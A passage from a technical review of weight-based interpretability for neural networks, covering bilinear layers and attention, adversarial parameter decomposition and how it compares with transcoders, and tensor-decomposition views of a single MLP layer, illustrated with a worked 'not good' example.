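The head uses these weights to sum value vectors, as usual. Unlike softmax weights, they can be negative and need not add up to one. Each weight is the product of two scores, each of degree two in the residual stream, and the value vector has degree one, so the output is a polynomial of degree five.

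Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, points out that removing softmax can reduce the computation attention needs on long texts. The usual method compares every pair of positions, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Without softmax, one can reorder the multiplications so that it grows only in proportion to the length. For heads of dimension 128, the reordered method needs less computation beyond about 16,000 tokens. Removing softmax also makes attention less flexible, because the matrix of attention weights can then have a rank of at most 128², a limit that softmax attention doesn't have.

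Normalisation remains a difficulty because it divides by a number that depends on the input. In their image networks, Dooms and colleagues divided by an average that they could absorb into the weights after training. Riggs normalised queries and keys in his language models and acknowledges that this part does not fit into a tensor.

### What bilinear models give up in performance

Bilinear layers have a reasonably good record in language models, though an early test was less favourable. *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* (2016) tested them in networks that used convolutions instead of attention. Bilinear layers reached a perplexity of 61, compared with 115 for purely linear layers, but gated layers lowered it by another 20 points. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so lower is better.)

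In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) compared types of MLP layer in a transformer that fills in missing passages of text. Layers with two sets of reading weights have three matrices instead of two, so he gave them a third fewer neurons to keep the number of parameters equal. After full training, the loss was 1.677 with ReLU, 1.648 with bilinear layers and 1.636 with SwiGLU, which gates with Swish. He trained each full model only once, but the order was the same in shorter runs, which he repeated four times. In those runs, the gap between ReLU and bilinear layers was several times larger than the variation between runs.

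Pearce and colleagues found a similar small disadvantage for bilinear layers relative to SwiGLU. With the same amount of data, their bilinear model had a loss of 1.337 and the SwiGLU model 1.321, and SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% less training. Each bilinear step was faster, so the difference nearly vanished when both models trained for the same time. Dooms and colleagues describe their networks as equal in accuracy to ReLU networks on the house-number task, but in their results the networks were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate.

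Replacing softmax attention as well has been tested less. Riggs trained four language models with about 500 million parameters each, combining bilinear or SwiGLU MLP layers with bilinear or softmax attention. The choice of MLP layer made almost no difference. The fully bilinear version needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss, even though bilinear attention added about 10% more parameters. Riggs assumed both kinds of attention take the same time per step, although softmax ran faster in practice because its code was optimised.

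At the size of GPT-2 small, the bilinear versions did much worse. Riggs suspects that they were at a disadvantage because others had tuned the training settings for softmax models of that size. He estimates that bilinear attention is somewhere between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax. These results come from one researcher working at modest sizes, so they don't show how the models would compare at the scale of deployed systems.

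### Test beds and possible replacements

The main objection to this work is that deployed models are not bilinear, which Tarasov and colleagues consider the practical obstacle. An exact analysis of a bilinear model therefore doesn't reveal what a model like Llama computes.

One reply is to convert existing models. A parameter β, usually 1, controls how quickly Swish's factor grows with g. At β = 0, the factor is always ½, which makes the layer bilinear. Pearce and colleagues gradually lowered β to zero in TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) over 120 million tokens of additional training, then trained it on another 280 million. Its loss ended about 0.05 higher than that of a copy given the same additional training without the change. That gap is small for so little training, and it was still shrinking. However, the converted model still has softmax attention, and its layers may compute things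 differently from the original's.

Researchers can also use bilinear models to check a method against an exact description of each layer. How far the results carry over to gated models depends on σ. If a gated neuron's two readings are both 3, its activation with Swish is about 8.6, close to the bilinear value of 9. If both readings are −3, the bilinear neuron again gives 9, but the gated one gives only about 0.4. A circuit that relies on a large activation in both cases could not work the same way in a deployed model with gated neurons.

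Riggs also considers whether bilinear models could replace ordinary ones. If they needed, say, 50% more resources, he doubts that companies would use them for their most capable systems. But he thinks smaller bilinear models, built for a single task, could be worth the extra resources where failures are serious, as in self-driving cars. This depends on understanding such a model thoroughly, which Riggs considers a higher priority than further tests of performance. So far, the published analyses of bilinear language models explain single features and layers, and the complete networks researchers have decomposed are small image classifiers.

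## Splitting the weights by what each input needs

Parameter decomposition also starts from the weights, but it works on ordinary transformers, with their nonlinearities and softmax attention intact. A model does not seem to use all its weights on every input. A matrix has no effect along directions that the current activations lack, and the weights of an inactive ReLU neuron contribute nothing. If a model uses different parts of its weights on different inputs, researchers can look for those parts by checking what they can remove on each input without changing the output.

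### More pieces than the rank

The method writes each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ.

Each outer product is a parameter subcomponent, which reads along its v and writes along its u, and Δ is the remainder. The SVD has a similar form, but it can't have more terms than the rank of W, and it ranks them by size alone. Parameter decomposition allows more subcomponents than the rank and evaluates them by their effect on the model's final output.

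The three feature directions at 120° in a plane show why this helps. If three ReLU neurons each read one of the directions, their weight matrix W has rows w₁, w₂ and w₃ and a rank of 2. On the input w₁, the readings are (1, −0.5, −0.5), which ReLU turns into (1, 0, 0). If we split W into three subcomponents, one per row, and remove the second and third, the readings become (1, 0, 0) and the output after ReLU is the same. By symmetry, each of the three inputs needs only one subcomponent. The SVD has two terms, but at least two of the three inputs need both. The three-way split works only because ReLU discards negative readings, which a method that uses only W cannot account for.

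In this example each subcomponent belongs to a single neuron. In general, a subcomponent can spread over many neurons or several attention heads.

### From attributions to adversarial search

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) began this line of work with attribution-based parameter decomposition. The method aimed to split a model's weights into parts that sum to the original and are as simple as possible, with only a few needed for any input. It used attributions to estimate how much each part mattered and kept a preset number of parts. Each part took as much memory as the whole model, and scaling beyond toy models remained an open problem.

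*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) greatly reduced the compute needed by restricting each part to a rank-one piece of a single matrix, but researchers then have to group the pieces to find mechanisms that span several matrices. It also replaced attributions with a more direct test, which removes pieces by random amounts and compares the outputs. The experiments still used toy models.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* introduced the newest version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, led by a group at the AI company Goodfire, used it to decompose all the attention and MLP matrices of a small language model. VPD keeps the rank-one pieces and random removals, and adds a search for the most damaging removals.

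### Causal importance and masks

At each token position, every subcomponent has a causal importance g between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that removing the subcomponent would change the model's output, and 0 means that removing it fully or partly would have no effect. A second transformer, trained together with the subcomponents, predicts these values from the inputs to all the decomposed matrices at every position, including later ones. A subcomponent's importance can therefore depend on text that is not yet available to the model at that position. This is reasonable because a key or value computed there may matter only for a later prediction.

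To test the predictions, the researchers multiply each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g) r,

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask has to be 1. If g is 0.6, it can be anything from 0.6 to 1, and if g is 0, it can take any value in the full range. The remainder Δ always has an importance of 0. The masked weights replace the original ones, and training penalises the KL divergence between the two outputs.

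If r were simply set to 0, so that only the subcomponents marked as important were kept, a lookup table could pass as a good decomposition. Suppose a layer multiplies a number by 2. Its weight could be split into ten subcomponents of weight 2, one for each of ten training inputs, and a remainder of −18, which add up to 2. If only the matching subcomponent is marked as important for each input, the output is always right. But when r can vary, a second subcomponent may stay switched on, and the layer then multiplies by 4 instead of 2.

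For this reason, VPD requires that one can remove the unimportant subcomponents in any combination. Two subcomponents that cancel each other both count as important, because one can remove them together but not separately. The rule also means that if one set of subcomponents accounts for the output on one text and another set does so on a second text, the two sets together should work on both.

There are too many combinations to test, and random samples tend to miss the worst ones. If 50 unimportant subcomponents each add 0.1 to a logit and 50 others each subtract 0.1, their total under random masks is typically about 0.3 away from zero. A mask that keeps the positive ones and removes the negative ones moves the logit by 5. VPD therefore also trains against masks that gradient ascent has adjusted to maximize the error. When the researchers trained without these adversarial masks, gradient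 ascent could afterwards find masks that made the output worse than random guessing.

The same arithmetic shows why requiring complete robustness would be unreasonable. A model with features in superposition has many small interference terms that normally cancel, and an adversary that could choose r values separately for each input could always make them add up instead. In evaluations, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use one set of r values for a whole batch of texts, so that it has to find systematic faults. In training, the adversary's values carry over from one batch to the next, which takes less compute than restarting the search each time.

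### Five losses

| Loss | What it penalises | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | A change in the output under the adversary's masks | Faithfulness in bad cases |
| Stochastic reconstruction | A change in the output under random masks | Faithfulness on average |
| Importance minimality | The sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents and positions | Few subcomponents per input |
| Frequency minimality | The same sum, with more weight on subcomponents that are often important | Simple subcomponents |
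| Remainder size | The squared entries of Δ | Subcomponents that add up to the original weights |

In the two minimality losses, the exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. At p = 2, the penalty for an importance of 0.25 is only 0.06, which makes the early stages easier to optimise. At p = 0.4 the penalty is 0.57, so by the end, pushing small values all the way to zero reduces the losses much more.

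The frequency loss is included because a rank-one matrix can still have two unrelated roles. Bushnaq and colleagues had seen signs of this in earlier decompositions, where some subcomponents seemed to have one role when the reading along v was positive and another when it was negative, much like gated neurons. Importance minimality gives no reason to split such a subcomponent, because one of the halves would be important wherever the whole was. The frequency loss multiplies a subcomponent's total importance s by log₂(1 + s). A subcomponent that is fully important at 1,000 positions then adds about 9,970 to the loss, while two that are each fully important at 500 positions add a combined 8,970 or so.

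### A 67-million-parameter model in 10,000 pieces

The model in the main experiment has four layers, six attention heads per layer and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings. The researchers gave its 24 attention and MLP matrices a total of 38,912 subcomponents. After training, 9,972 were still live, meaning their average importance was above one millionth. On average, 205 of these, or 2.1%, were important at any one position.

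The method can split a matrix into more subcomponents than its rank, but across all 24 matrices it used fewer than their combined maximum rank of 18,432 (768 each). The query matrix in the second layer has only 15 live subcomponents. According to the decomposition, almost everything else in that matrix can be removed on nearly every input.

Several kinds of mask can be used to measure how well the subcomponents reproduce the model. "Compute recovered" in the table is the share of the original training run that the model needed to reach the same loss as the masked subcomponents.

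| Weights in use, without the remainder | Prediction loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Importance values used as masks | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The original model had already reached 2.94 after 12% of its training, so the increase from 2.71 to 2.94 means that the short list of important subcomponents leaves out much of what the model learned later. One earlier study reported a comparable figure of about 10% for a GPT-4 sparse autoencoder that replaced only a single layer. VPD therefore does fairly well by comparison, though the two models are too different for an exact ranking.

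Results under the adversary are worse. After 20 steps of search, the KL divergence from the original output is 0.83. It rises to 1.35 after 40 steps, 3.84 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. For comparison, a uniform guess over the model's 50,277 tokens cannot have a KL divergence above 10.8. The adversary can make the model confidently wrong by changing only subcomponents that supposedly don't matter. Some sensitivity is acceptable, for the reasons already given, but Bushnaq and colleagues have no principled way to say how much. They suggest asking whether the decomposition withstands the removals that someone would realistically make. By that standard it may be good enough for many purposes, but it was trained to make these subcomponents removable in any combination, and it meets that target only against a weak search.

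### Comparison with transcoders

Transcoders replace an MLP layer with a different network, whereas a masked VPD model keeps the original architecture and differs only in the values of its weights. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the two by replacing all four MLP layers at once and measuring the increase in prediction loss. They trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders in the usual way, to match each layer's output. VPD increased the loss less than the transcoders did, whether the comparison held fixed the number of active units per matrix, active units per MLP layer or active parameters.

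This comparison favours VPD, because its training objective is the final output and that is also what the test measures. The researchers therefore trained new transcoders on the final output. They had to choose whether each transcoder would read the original model's stream or a stream that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The increases in loss show how much this choice matters:

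| Method | Tested on the original stream | Tested on a stream with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained on the original stream | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on a stream with errors | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

When the training objectives match, VPD no longer has a clear lead. The best transcoders do better under the conditions they trained for but fail badly under the others, and cross-layer transcoders show the same pattern. Bushnaq and colleagues infer that the transcoders learn to compensate for each other's errors instead of reproducing what each layer does. This explanation is convincing because a faithful copy of a layer would work on either stream.

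It is less clear how much of VPD's stability comes from decomposing weights. VPD trains on random subsets of masked matrices, which resemble both test conditions, while each transcoder was trained on only one. Transcoders trained on both conditions might be stable too. VPD also trained on about 13 billion tokens, compared with 500 million for each transcoder.

To compare interpretability, the researchers showed a language model several texts on which a unit was active and one on which it was not, and asked it to find the intruder. VPD subcomponents scored about as well as the transcoders trained layer by layer, but only after the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1. This cutoff is defensible because it raises the prediction loss only from 2.94 to 2.95. The transcoders trained on the final output reconstructed the model better than those trained layer by layer, but scored lower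 than VPD.

### A stable number of pieces, but different pieces

Larger transcoders and sparse autoencoders tend to split their features. VPD largely avoids this, because a subcomponent that fits only a narrow set of inputs causes errors when the masks leave it on for other inputs. In each of four runs spanning an eightfold range of capacity, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents were active at least once per million tokens. In the transcoders, the number of active features grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

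Comparing writing directions leads to the same conclusion. 57% of the features in a per-layer transcoder had more than one match in a larger one, where a match is a pair of writing directions with a cosine similarity above 0.5. Between the smallest and largest VPD runs, the figure was 2.7%.

Although the count is stable, VPD does not find the same subcomponents every time. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it from several random seeds and matched each subcomponent with the most similar one from another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.52 for reading directions and 0.48 for writing directions. Per-layer transcoders reached 0.81 with ordinary training and 0.44 when trained on the final output. The training objective may therefore explain much of the difference, but on this test VPD does worse than the standard method it is meant to improve on. The researchers suggest that a network may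 have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, one can still use a particular subcomponent to explain or edit the model, but the list is not the model's unique set of mechanisms.

### Attention that spans several heads

Attention layers are where VPD adds most to the earlier methods. A layer's query matrix contains the rows of all its heads, so the writing vector of a query subcomponent has a section for each head. The same goes for key subcomponents. With x as the stream vector at the position attended to and y as the one at the current position, a head's attention score at distance d is

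Σ (v_K·x)(u_K·Rᵈu_Q)(v_Q·y),

leaving out the constant √n. The sum runs over all pairs of a key subcomponent and a query subcomponent, and u_K and u_Q are the sections for that head. The middle factor depends only on the weights and the distance. The other two say how strongly the current text activates the pair. This splits the score into separate rules, which the symmetric and antisymmetric parts of a head's matrix could not do.

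In the second layer, one head gives most of its attention to the previous token, so researchers would ordinarily call it the previous-token head. Bushnaq and colleagues traced the behaviour to a query subcomponent that is important at 96.7% of positions and a key subcomponent that is important at 99.8%. In several heads, these two interact most strongly at short distances. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had given them much attention. Removing any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect.

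The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent for boundaries such as punctuation and line breaks, and this key subcomponent is important at 16% of positions. The pair makes heads attend to earlier boundaries, and how far back they attend differs from head to head. So a head can take part in several behaviours and share each of them with other heads.

Most query and key subcomponents have some weight in every head. That alone is weak evidence that the heads share computation, because the method does not confine a subcomponent to one head. The removal experiment is much stronger evidence, though it covers only one behaviour in one layer of a small model.

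In a more selective case, a query subcomponent activates strongly on verbs such as "is" and "seems" but is usually important only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, because two key subcomponents respond to those words. After "she" or "they", it can activate just as strongly, but without a matching key the activation doesn't produce attention. VPD therefore needs to measure importance as well as activation. The rule is crude, since a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

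### Small circuits that leave out too much

Bushnaq and colleagues also looked for the subcomponents behind single predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They fitted new importance values for this prediction alone. Six subcomponents were enough to make the prediction when they tested only removing all the unimportant ones at once. Four of the six carry information about gender from "princess" to "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. On their own, the six raise the probability of "her" to 0.895.

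But under the adversary's masks, the probability falls below 0.0005. The six subcomponents promote "her" but don't suppress the pathways that lead to other words. When the researchers included the adversary in the fitting, 150 subcomponents remained, and its masks still lowered the probability to 0.443.

An adversary run on a single prompt cannot share its masks across many texts, so it may be exploiting interference that matters only there. The researchers reduced this risk by letting it change only subcomponents that were important somewhere in the prompt. A simpler warning sign is that the six-piece circuit gives "her" a higher probability than the full model does, so it must leave out something that normally lowers that probability. This is relevant to the neuron circuits found by Arora and colleagues, who also removed everything outside the circuit in a single combination.

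For the prompt "The prince lost", the circuit for "his" has 160 subcomponents, 95 of which also appear at the same positions in the circuit for "her". When reduced to six subcomponents, the "his" circuit predicts "his" even if the prompt contains "princess", which suggests that the model predicts the male pronoun by default.

### Editing the model by hand

If a subcomponent has one clear role, changing it should change the model's behaviour in a predictable way. Bushnaq and colleagues picked a subcomponent in the third layer's MLP output matrix that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly anywhere else. They replaced its writing vector with one based on the unembedding vector of "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. A rule based only on the token could not do this, because colons have many other uses.

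They compared the edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small low-rank change to a matrix. With ten training examples, LoRA disturbed nearby tokens less than the hand edit but disturbed the rest of the text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The hand edit itself needed no training examples, although the researchers had also used the subcomponent to find the examples for LoRA. They acknowledge choosing a behaviour for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents.

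*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, combined the two approaches by training selected subcomponents. Performance improved when the experimenter switched to a single subcomponent whose description mentioned only German. These are isolated cases, but they test the descriptions more directly than an intruder test does, because an edit based on a wrong description would probably fail.

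### Cost, scale and the choice of losses

The decomposition takes a lot of compute for such a small model. Judging by its dimensions, the network that predicts causal importance has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model being decomposed. Each training step also includes several rounds of adversarial search. For a new model, the researchers expect to retune at least the importance loss and two learning rates.

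The first outside test of VPD does not support the claim, made in a forum post on *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, that the approach is "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied VPD to one matrix in each of three larger models. On Gemma-2 2B, VPD's intruder score was 0.20, the level expected from guessing, while the paper's own method scored 0.62. On average, two VPD subcomponents shared 44% of the tokens on which at least one was active, compared with 3% for the paper's method. The test has limits, since Cao and colleagues were promoting an alternative, decomposed one matrix at a time and trained on 2 billion tokens, but a score at chance level is hard to explain by an unfavourable set-up alone.

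Cao and colleagues blame the training signal, which travels back from the final output through all the later layers. When they added a loss for reconstructing the matrix's own output, VPD's subcomponents became more interpretable and overlapped less, though they still did worse than the rival method's. Bushnaq and colleagues had deliberately left out such a loss because some of a layer's activity is interference that has no effect on the model's predictions, and a good decomposition shouldn't have to reproduce it. The same disagreement arises with dictionaries, where the features that best reconstruct activations can differ from those that best preserve the output. In larger models, some local training signal may be necessary even if it makes the subcomponents reproduce activity that doesn't affect predictions.

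The losses meant to produce simple subcomponents also lack a firm basis. Bushnaq and colleagues chose the frequency loss largely by trial and error, and they say they have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent is. Having few active subcomponents doesn't guarantee a simple computation either. In an MLP layer, each neuron sums the contributions from the input matrix's subcomponents and applies its nonlinearity to the total, so the effect of one subcomponent can depend on all the others. In a preliminary measurement, many of the strong interactions were within groups of related subcomponents or involved a few subcomponents that interact with almost everything. The measurement only estimates how much subcomponents overlap at the neurons, and a full account of the layer would also have to include what the neurons do with the sums.

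## One layer written in four ways

A fixed tensor describes a bilinear layer exactly, so we can write the layer as a list of neurons, a set of eigenvectors, a table of interactions between dictionary features, or a table of tokens, and compare these four forms using algebra.

### Neurons as rank-one terms

Suppose a neuron has reading weights l and r and writing vector d, so that it adds (l·x)(r·x)d to the stream. As noted earlier, the neurons already form a CP decomposition of the layer's tensor. With ⊗ for the outer product, it is

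T = d₁ ⊗ l₁ ⊗ r₁ + d₂ ⊗ l₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + dₘ ⊗ lₘ ⊗ rₘ.

*CP-MLPs* (Arefin, Heidari and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to compare layers whose neurons have two different sets of reading weights, l and r, with layers in which l = r.

Eigenvectors split the same tensor differently. For a chosen output direction, each eigenvector v with eigenvalue λ contributes a term λ v ⊗ v. Collecting these terms for every output coordinate gives another CP decomposition, of the symmetrised tensor. It is usually much longer, because each output has its own eigenvectors, while one neuron can write to all the outputs at once. With a stream of 512 coordinates, there can be 512 eigenvectors for each of 512 outputs, or 262,144 terms, compared with 2,048 terms for a layer of 2,048 neurons.

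### "Not good" with two neurons or one

This example is an illustration, not a published circuit. Suppose an attention head has copied "not" to a position that also represents "good". Let x₁ be the strength of "not" at that position and x₂ the strength of "good". The output is how much the layer raises "bad".

One version of the layer has two neurons. The first has l = r = (1, 1) and d = ¼, and the second has l = r = (1, −1) and d = −¼. Another version has a single neuron with l = (1, 0), r = (0, 1) and d = 1.

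| Input (x₁, x₂) | First of two neurons | Second of two neurons | Their sum | Single neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" (1, 0) | ¼ | −¼ | 0 | 0 |
| "good" (0, 1) | ¼ | −¼ | 0 | 0 |
| "not good" (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two versions agree on every input, by the identity used earlier for gated neurons:

¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)² = x₁x₂.

The interaction matrix of the two-neuron version has rows (0, ½) and (½, 0). The single neuron's matrix has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), but only the symmetric part affects the output, and that is the same for both. Its eigenvalues are ½ and −½, with eigenvectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each eigenvector is a direction that one neuron reads along in the two-neuron version, while the single neuron reads along neither. The eigenvectors therefore don't determine how many neurons the layer has. The trained negation circuit described earlier also had one large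 positive and one large negative eigenvalue.

Arefin and colleagues prove how many neurons a single output requires. If the output's matrix has p positive and q negative eigenvalues, a layer with l = r needs p + q neurons, and a layer with separate reading weights needs only the larger of p and q. With separate weights, one neuron can supply one positive and one negative direction, as in "not good". It can't supply two of the same sign, so x₁² + x₂² needs two neurons in either kind of layer. When the researchers trained small layers on artificial targets with eight inputs, the error fell to machine precision at the predicted widths but stayed close to the variance of the target with one neuron fewer.

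### What the function leaves open

The neurons can differ for two reasons. First, the same tensor can be split into terms in more than one way. For example, the original pair has the same tensor as two neurons with d = ½, one with l = (1, 0) and r = (0, 1) and the other with l and r exchanged. *On the Uniqueness of the Canonical Polyadic Decomposition of third-order tensors* (2013) notes that Kruskal's condition is necessary as well as sufficient for uniqueness when there are two or three terms. The original pair fails the condition because both neurons write to the same output, so the k-ranks are 1, 2 and 2, which add up to 5 when the condition requires at least 6.

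Second, different tensors can have the same symmetric part. Suppose each neuron of the original pair also writes 1 to a second output, so that the writing vectors are (¼, 1) and (−¼, 1). All three k-ranks are now 2, so Kruskal's condition holds and this tensor has only one decomposition into two terms. The layer's outputs are x₁x₂ and 2x₁² + 2x₂², but a different pair of neurons can compute the same outputs. One multiplies x₁ by x₂ and has writing vector (1, −4), and the other squares x₁ + x₂ and has writing vector (0, 2). This pair has a different tensor, so Kruskal's condition doesn't rule it out. Different sets of neurons can therefore compute the same function even when the decomposition of the weights is unique.

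This freedom exists partly because each neuron multiplies only two readings. A quadratic function of two variables has three coefficients, so the squares of any four readings in a plane are linearly related, whereas the cubes of four readings along different directions never are. If two neurons in a plane cubed different readings, no other pair of cubing neurons could compute the same function, apart from rescaled copies. *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves more generally that, when a network has one hidden layer and its activation function is a polynomial of high enough degree, the function the network computes determines its neurons up to their order, provided that none are inactive or duplicates. *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions with Bounded Input Degree* (2026) extends this to deep networks without biases,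 for almost all polynomials of high enough degree. These theorems show that the ambiguity in "not good" isn't a general property of neural networks, but they don't settle whether deployed gated layers have it, because they cover only neurons with one set of reading weights and polynomial activations.

### Why Kruskal's condition fails for a wide layer

A typical layer has far more neurons than stream coordinates. With n coordinates and 4n neurons, each k-rank is at most n, because more than n vectors in n dimensions can't be linearly independent. The three k-ranks therefore add up to at most 3n, while the condition requires

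2 × 4n + 2 = 8n + 2.

The condition fails for every layer of this shape, whatever its weights. The decomposition may still be unique, because for more than three terms the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

For n = 512, Kruskal's condition can cover at most 767 terms, but other theorems cover many more. Chiantini and Ottaviani (2011), in *On generic identifiability of 3-tensors of small rank*, prove that almost every tensor of this size with up to 65,536 terms has only one such decomposition. A later bound, reviewed by Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel (2025) in *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks*, raises the limit to about 87,000. A layer with 2,048 neurons is well within both limits.

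"Almost every" excludes a set of tensors with zero volume, and training could produce weights in that set. Any two neurons with parallel writing vectors put the weights there, because one can split their combined term in a different way, as in the "not good" example. *Generic uniqueness conditions for the canonical polyadic decomposition and INDSCAL* (2014) notes that researchers have studied uniqueness less for neurons with l = r.

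These theorems also concern the tensor, while the function depends only on its symmetric part. Counting free numbers gives a rough idea of how much this matters. In the example with two outputs, the two neurons have eight free numbers, not counting rescaling, but the function has only six coefficients, so some ambiguity was inevitable. In the 512-dimensional layer, the neurons have about 3 million free numbers and the function has about 67 million coefficients. The count gives no reason to expect a second set of 2,048 neurons that computes the same function, but it doesn't rule one out.

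### Features and tokens as axes

A dictionary does not split the tensor into terms. It supplies new axes for it. If x is a sum of features with strengths z₁, z₂, … and decoder directions p₁, p₂, …, and Q is the interaction matrix for one output, then

xᵀQx = Σ z_b z_c (p_bᵀQp_c), summed over all b and c.

The numbers p_bᵀQp_c are the same kind of feature interactions used to find the negation circuit. If the output is also a dictionary feature, *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* computes its activation by applying ReLU to the sum. When 32 input features are active, only 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries of a possibly very large table contribute to that sum.

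The formula is exact only if the dictionary reconstructs x perfectly. If the reconstruction leaves an error ε, the output also contains 2Σz_b p_bᵀQε + εᵀQε (again for symmetric Q), which the feature table omits. Even a small error can matter if Q is large in the direction of ε.

Tokens can label the axes in the same way. The unembedding vector of "bad" selects the output, and the embedding of "good" gives one input axis. The vector for "not" arrives through an attention head, so its axis is the embedding multiplied by the head's output-value matrix. The entry for these three tokens measures how strongly "not" and "good" together raise the output for "bad", before the final normalisation. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the full table would have about 3 × 10¹³ entries, but all of its information is already in the layer's tensor and the token vectors.

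A dictionary's axes depend on the text used to train it, unlike the tensor. If "not" and "good" often occur separately, training favours a direction for each. If "good" appears in the training text only after "not", the inputs are (1, 0) and (1, 1). The sparsity penalty then favours one feature for "not" alone and another for "not good", because only one is active at a time. All three choices of axes below give the correct output of 1 for "not good".

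| Axes, each of length one | Strengths on (1, 1) | First axis with itself | Second axis with itself | Between the axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and "good" | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| "not" and "not good" | 0 and 1.41 | 0 | ½ | 0.35 |
| The two eigenvectors | 1.41 and 0 | ½ | −½ | 0 |

With the first dictionary, "bad" rises because two features interact, while with the second a single feature raises it. Both descriptions are correct for the text the dictionaries were trained on. But if "good" later appears alone, the second dictionary would have to represent it as "not good" minus "not", which an autoencoder can't do because its activations can't be negative.

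### Which parts are needed on "not"

On the input (1, 0), the two neurons contribute ¼ and −¼. Removing both leaves the output at 0, but removing only one changes it. A circuit search that removes everything outside the circuit at once could therefore discard both neurons, but a parameter decomposition with separate pieces for each neuron would count both as important. In the single-neuron version, which computes the same function, the neuron is inactive on (1, 0) and doesn't count as important.

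Parameter decomposition can avoid this difference because its pieces don't have to correspond to individual neurons. In the two-neuron version, each reading matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Splitting each matrix by columns gives one piece that passes "not" to both neurons and another that passes "good" to both, with its sign reversed for the second neuron. The writing weights (¼, −¼) can stay together as one piece. If any of these pieces is then weakened by any amount, the two neurons still receive readings of the same size on (1, 0) and on (0, 1), so their contributions cancel.

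Splitting by columns gives five pieces. None is needed on "not" or "good" alone, and all five are needed on "not good". Splitting by neuron gives six pieces. All six are needed on each single word, and three are needed on "not good". Over the three inputs, the total is 5 for columns and 15 for neurons, so a penalty on the number of important pieces favours the split by columns. This calculation shows that the method's objective can recover the product from weights in which it is hard to see. It does not show that training would find this solution in a large model.

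### Ordinary MLP layers, one input at a time

An ordinary ReLU neuron can also give the right answers for "not good". ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 0 on (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 1 on (1, 1). But it differs from the product x₁x₂ on other inputs. On (2, 2) it gives 3 instead of 4, and on (½, ½) it gives 0 instead of ¼.

No fixed third-order tensor describes such a layer. *Weight-based Decomposition* points out that these nonlinearities typically create interactions of every order between input features.

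Arefin and colleagues deal with gated layers by separating the interactions by degree. If g and u are the gate and input readings of a neuron with Swish, its activation for small g is

½gu + ¼g²u − (1/48)g⁴u + ….

Each degree of the series has its own tensor, with one term per neuron. The second-order tensor is half that of a bilinear layer with the same weights. But the series converges only when g is between −π and π, so it can't describe the strong activations that researchers usually study.

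Gated neurons can still compute some products exactly. Subtracting Swish(−g) from Swish(g) leaves g, so two neurons with opposite gate weights, the same input weights and opposite writing vectors compute x₁x₂. On "not good", they contribute about 0.73 and 0.27 to the product. Arefin and colleagues found that trained gated layers with separate reading weights computed products almost exactly with two neurons.

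A more general approach is to describe the layer near one input by its Jacobian, as in the comparison of transcoders with gated layers. For a layer without gates, which computes Dφ(Ex), the sum over neurons is simpler:

J = Σ φ′(eᵢ·x) dᵢeᵢᵀ,

where φ′ is the slope of the activation function. *SCALAR* (2025) derives this form from the chain rule. Each neuron's reading and writing directions stay fixed, and only its coefficient depends on the input. In a gated layer, the reading directions change with the input too.

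For a bilinear layer, the corresponding sum is

J = Σ dᵢ((rᵢ·x)lᵢ + (lᵢ·x)rᵢ)ᵀ.

This is linear in x, so the tensor gives the local map at every input. In an ordinary layer, one has to recalculate the coefficients for each input. The same local map can be split into terms in more than one way. At (1, 0), the slopes of x₁x₂ are (0, 1), so adding "good" raises "bad" and adding more "not" does nothing. The single neuron gives these slopes as one term, and the pair gives them as the sum of (½, ½) and (−½, ½).

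Dictionary features can serve as axes for the local map as well. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, place one autoencoder on each side of an MLP layer. With p as an input feature's decoder direction and q as an output feature's encoder direction, the slope between the two features, while both are active, is

Σ (q·dᵢ) φ′(eᵢ·x) (eᵢ·p).

Each neuron again supplies one term. Farnik and colleagues found that the map between their features was mostly linear in Pythia models, so local slopes are informative there. But slopes can be misleading for products. Both slopes of x₁x₂ are zero at (0, 0), even though adding both words raises the output by 1.

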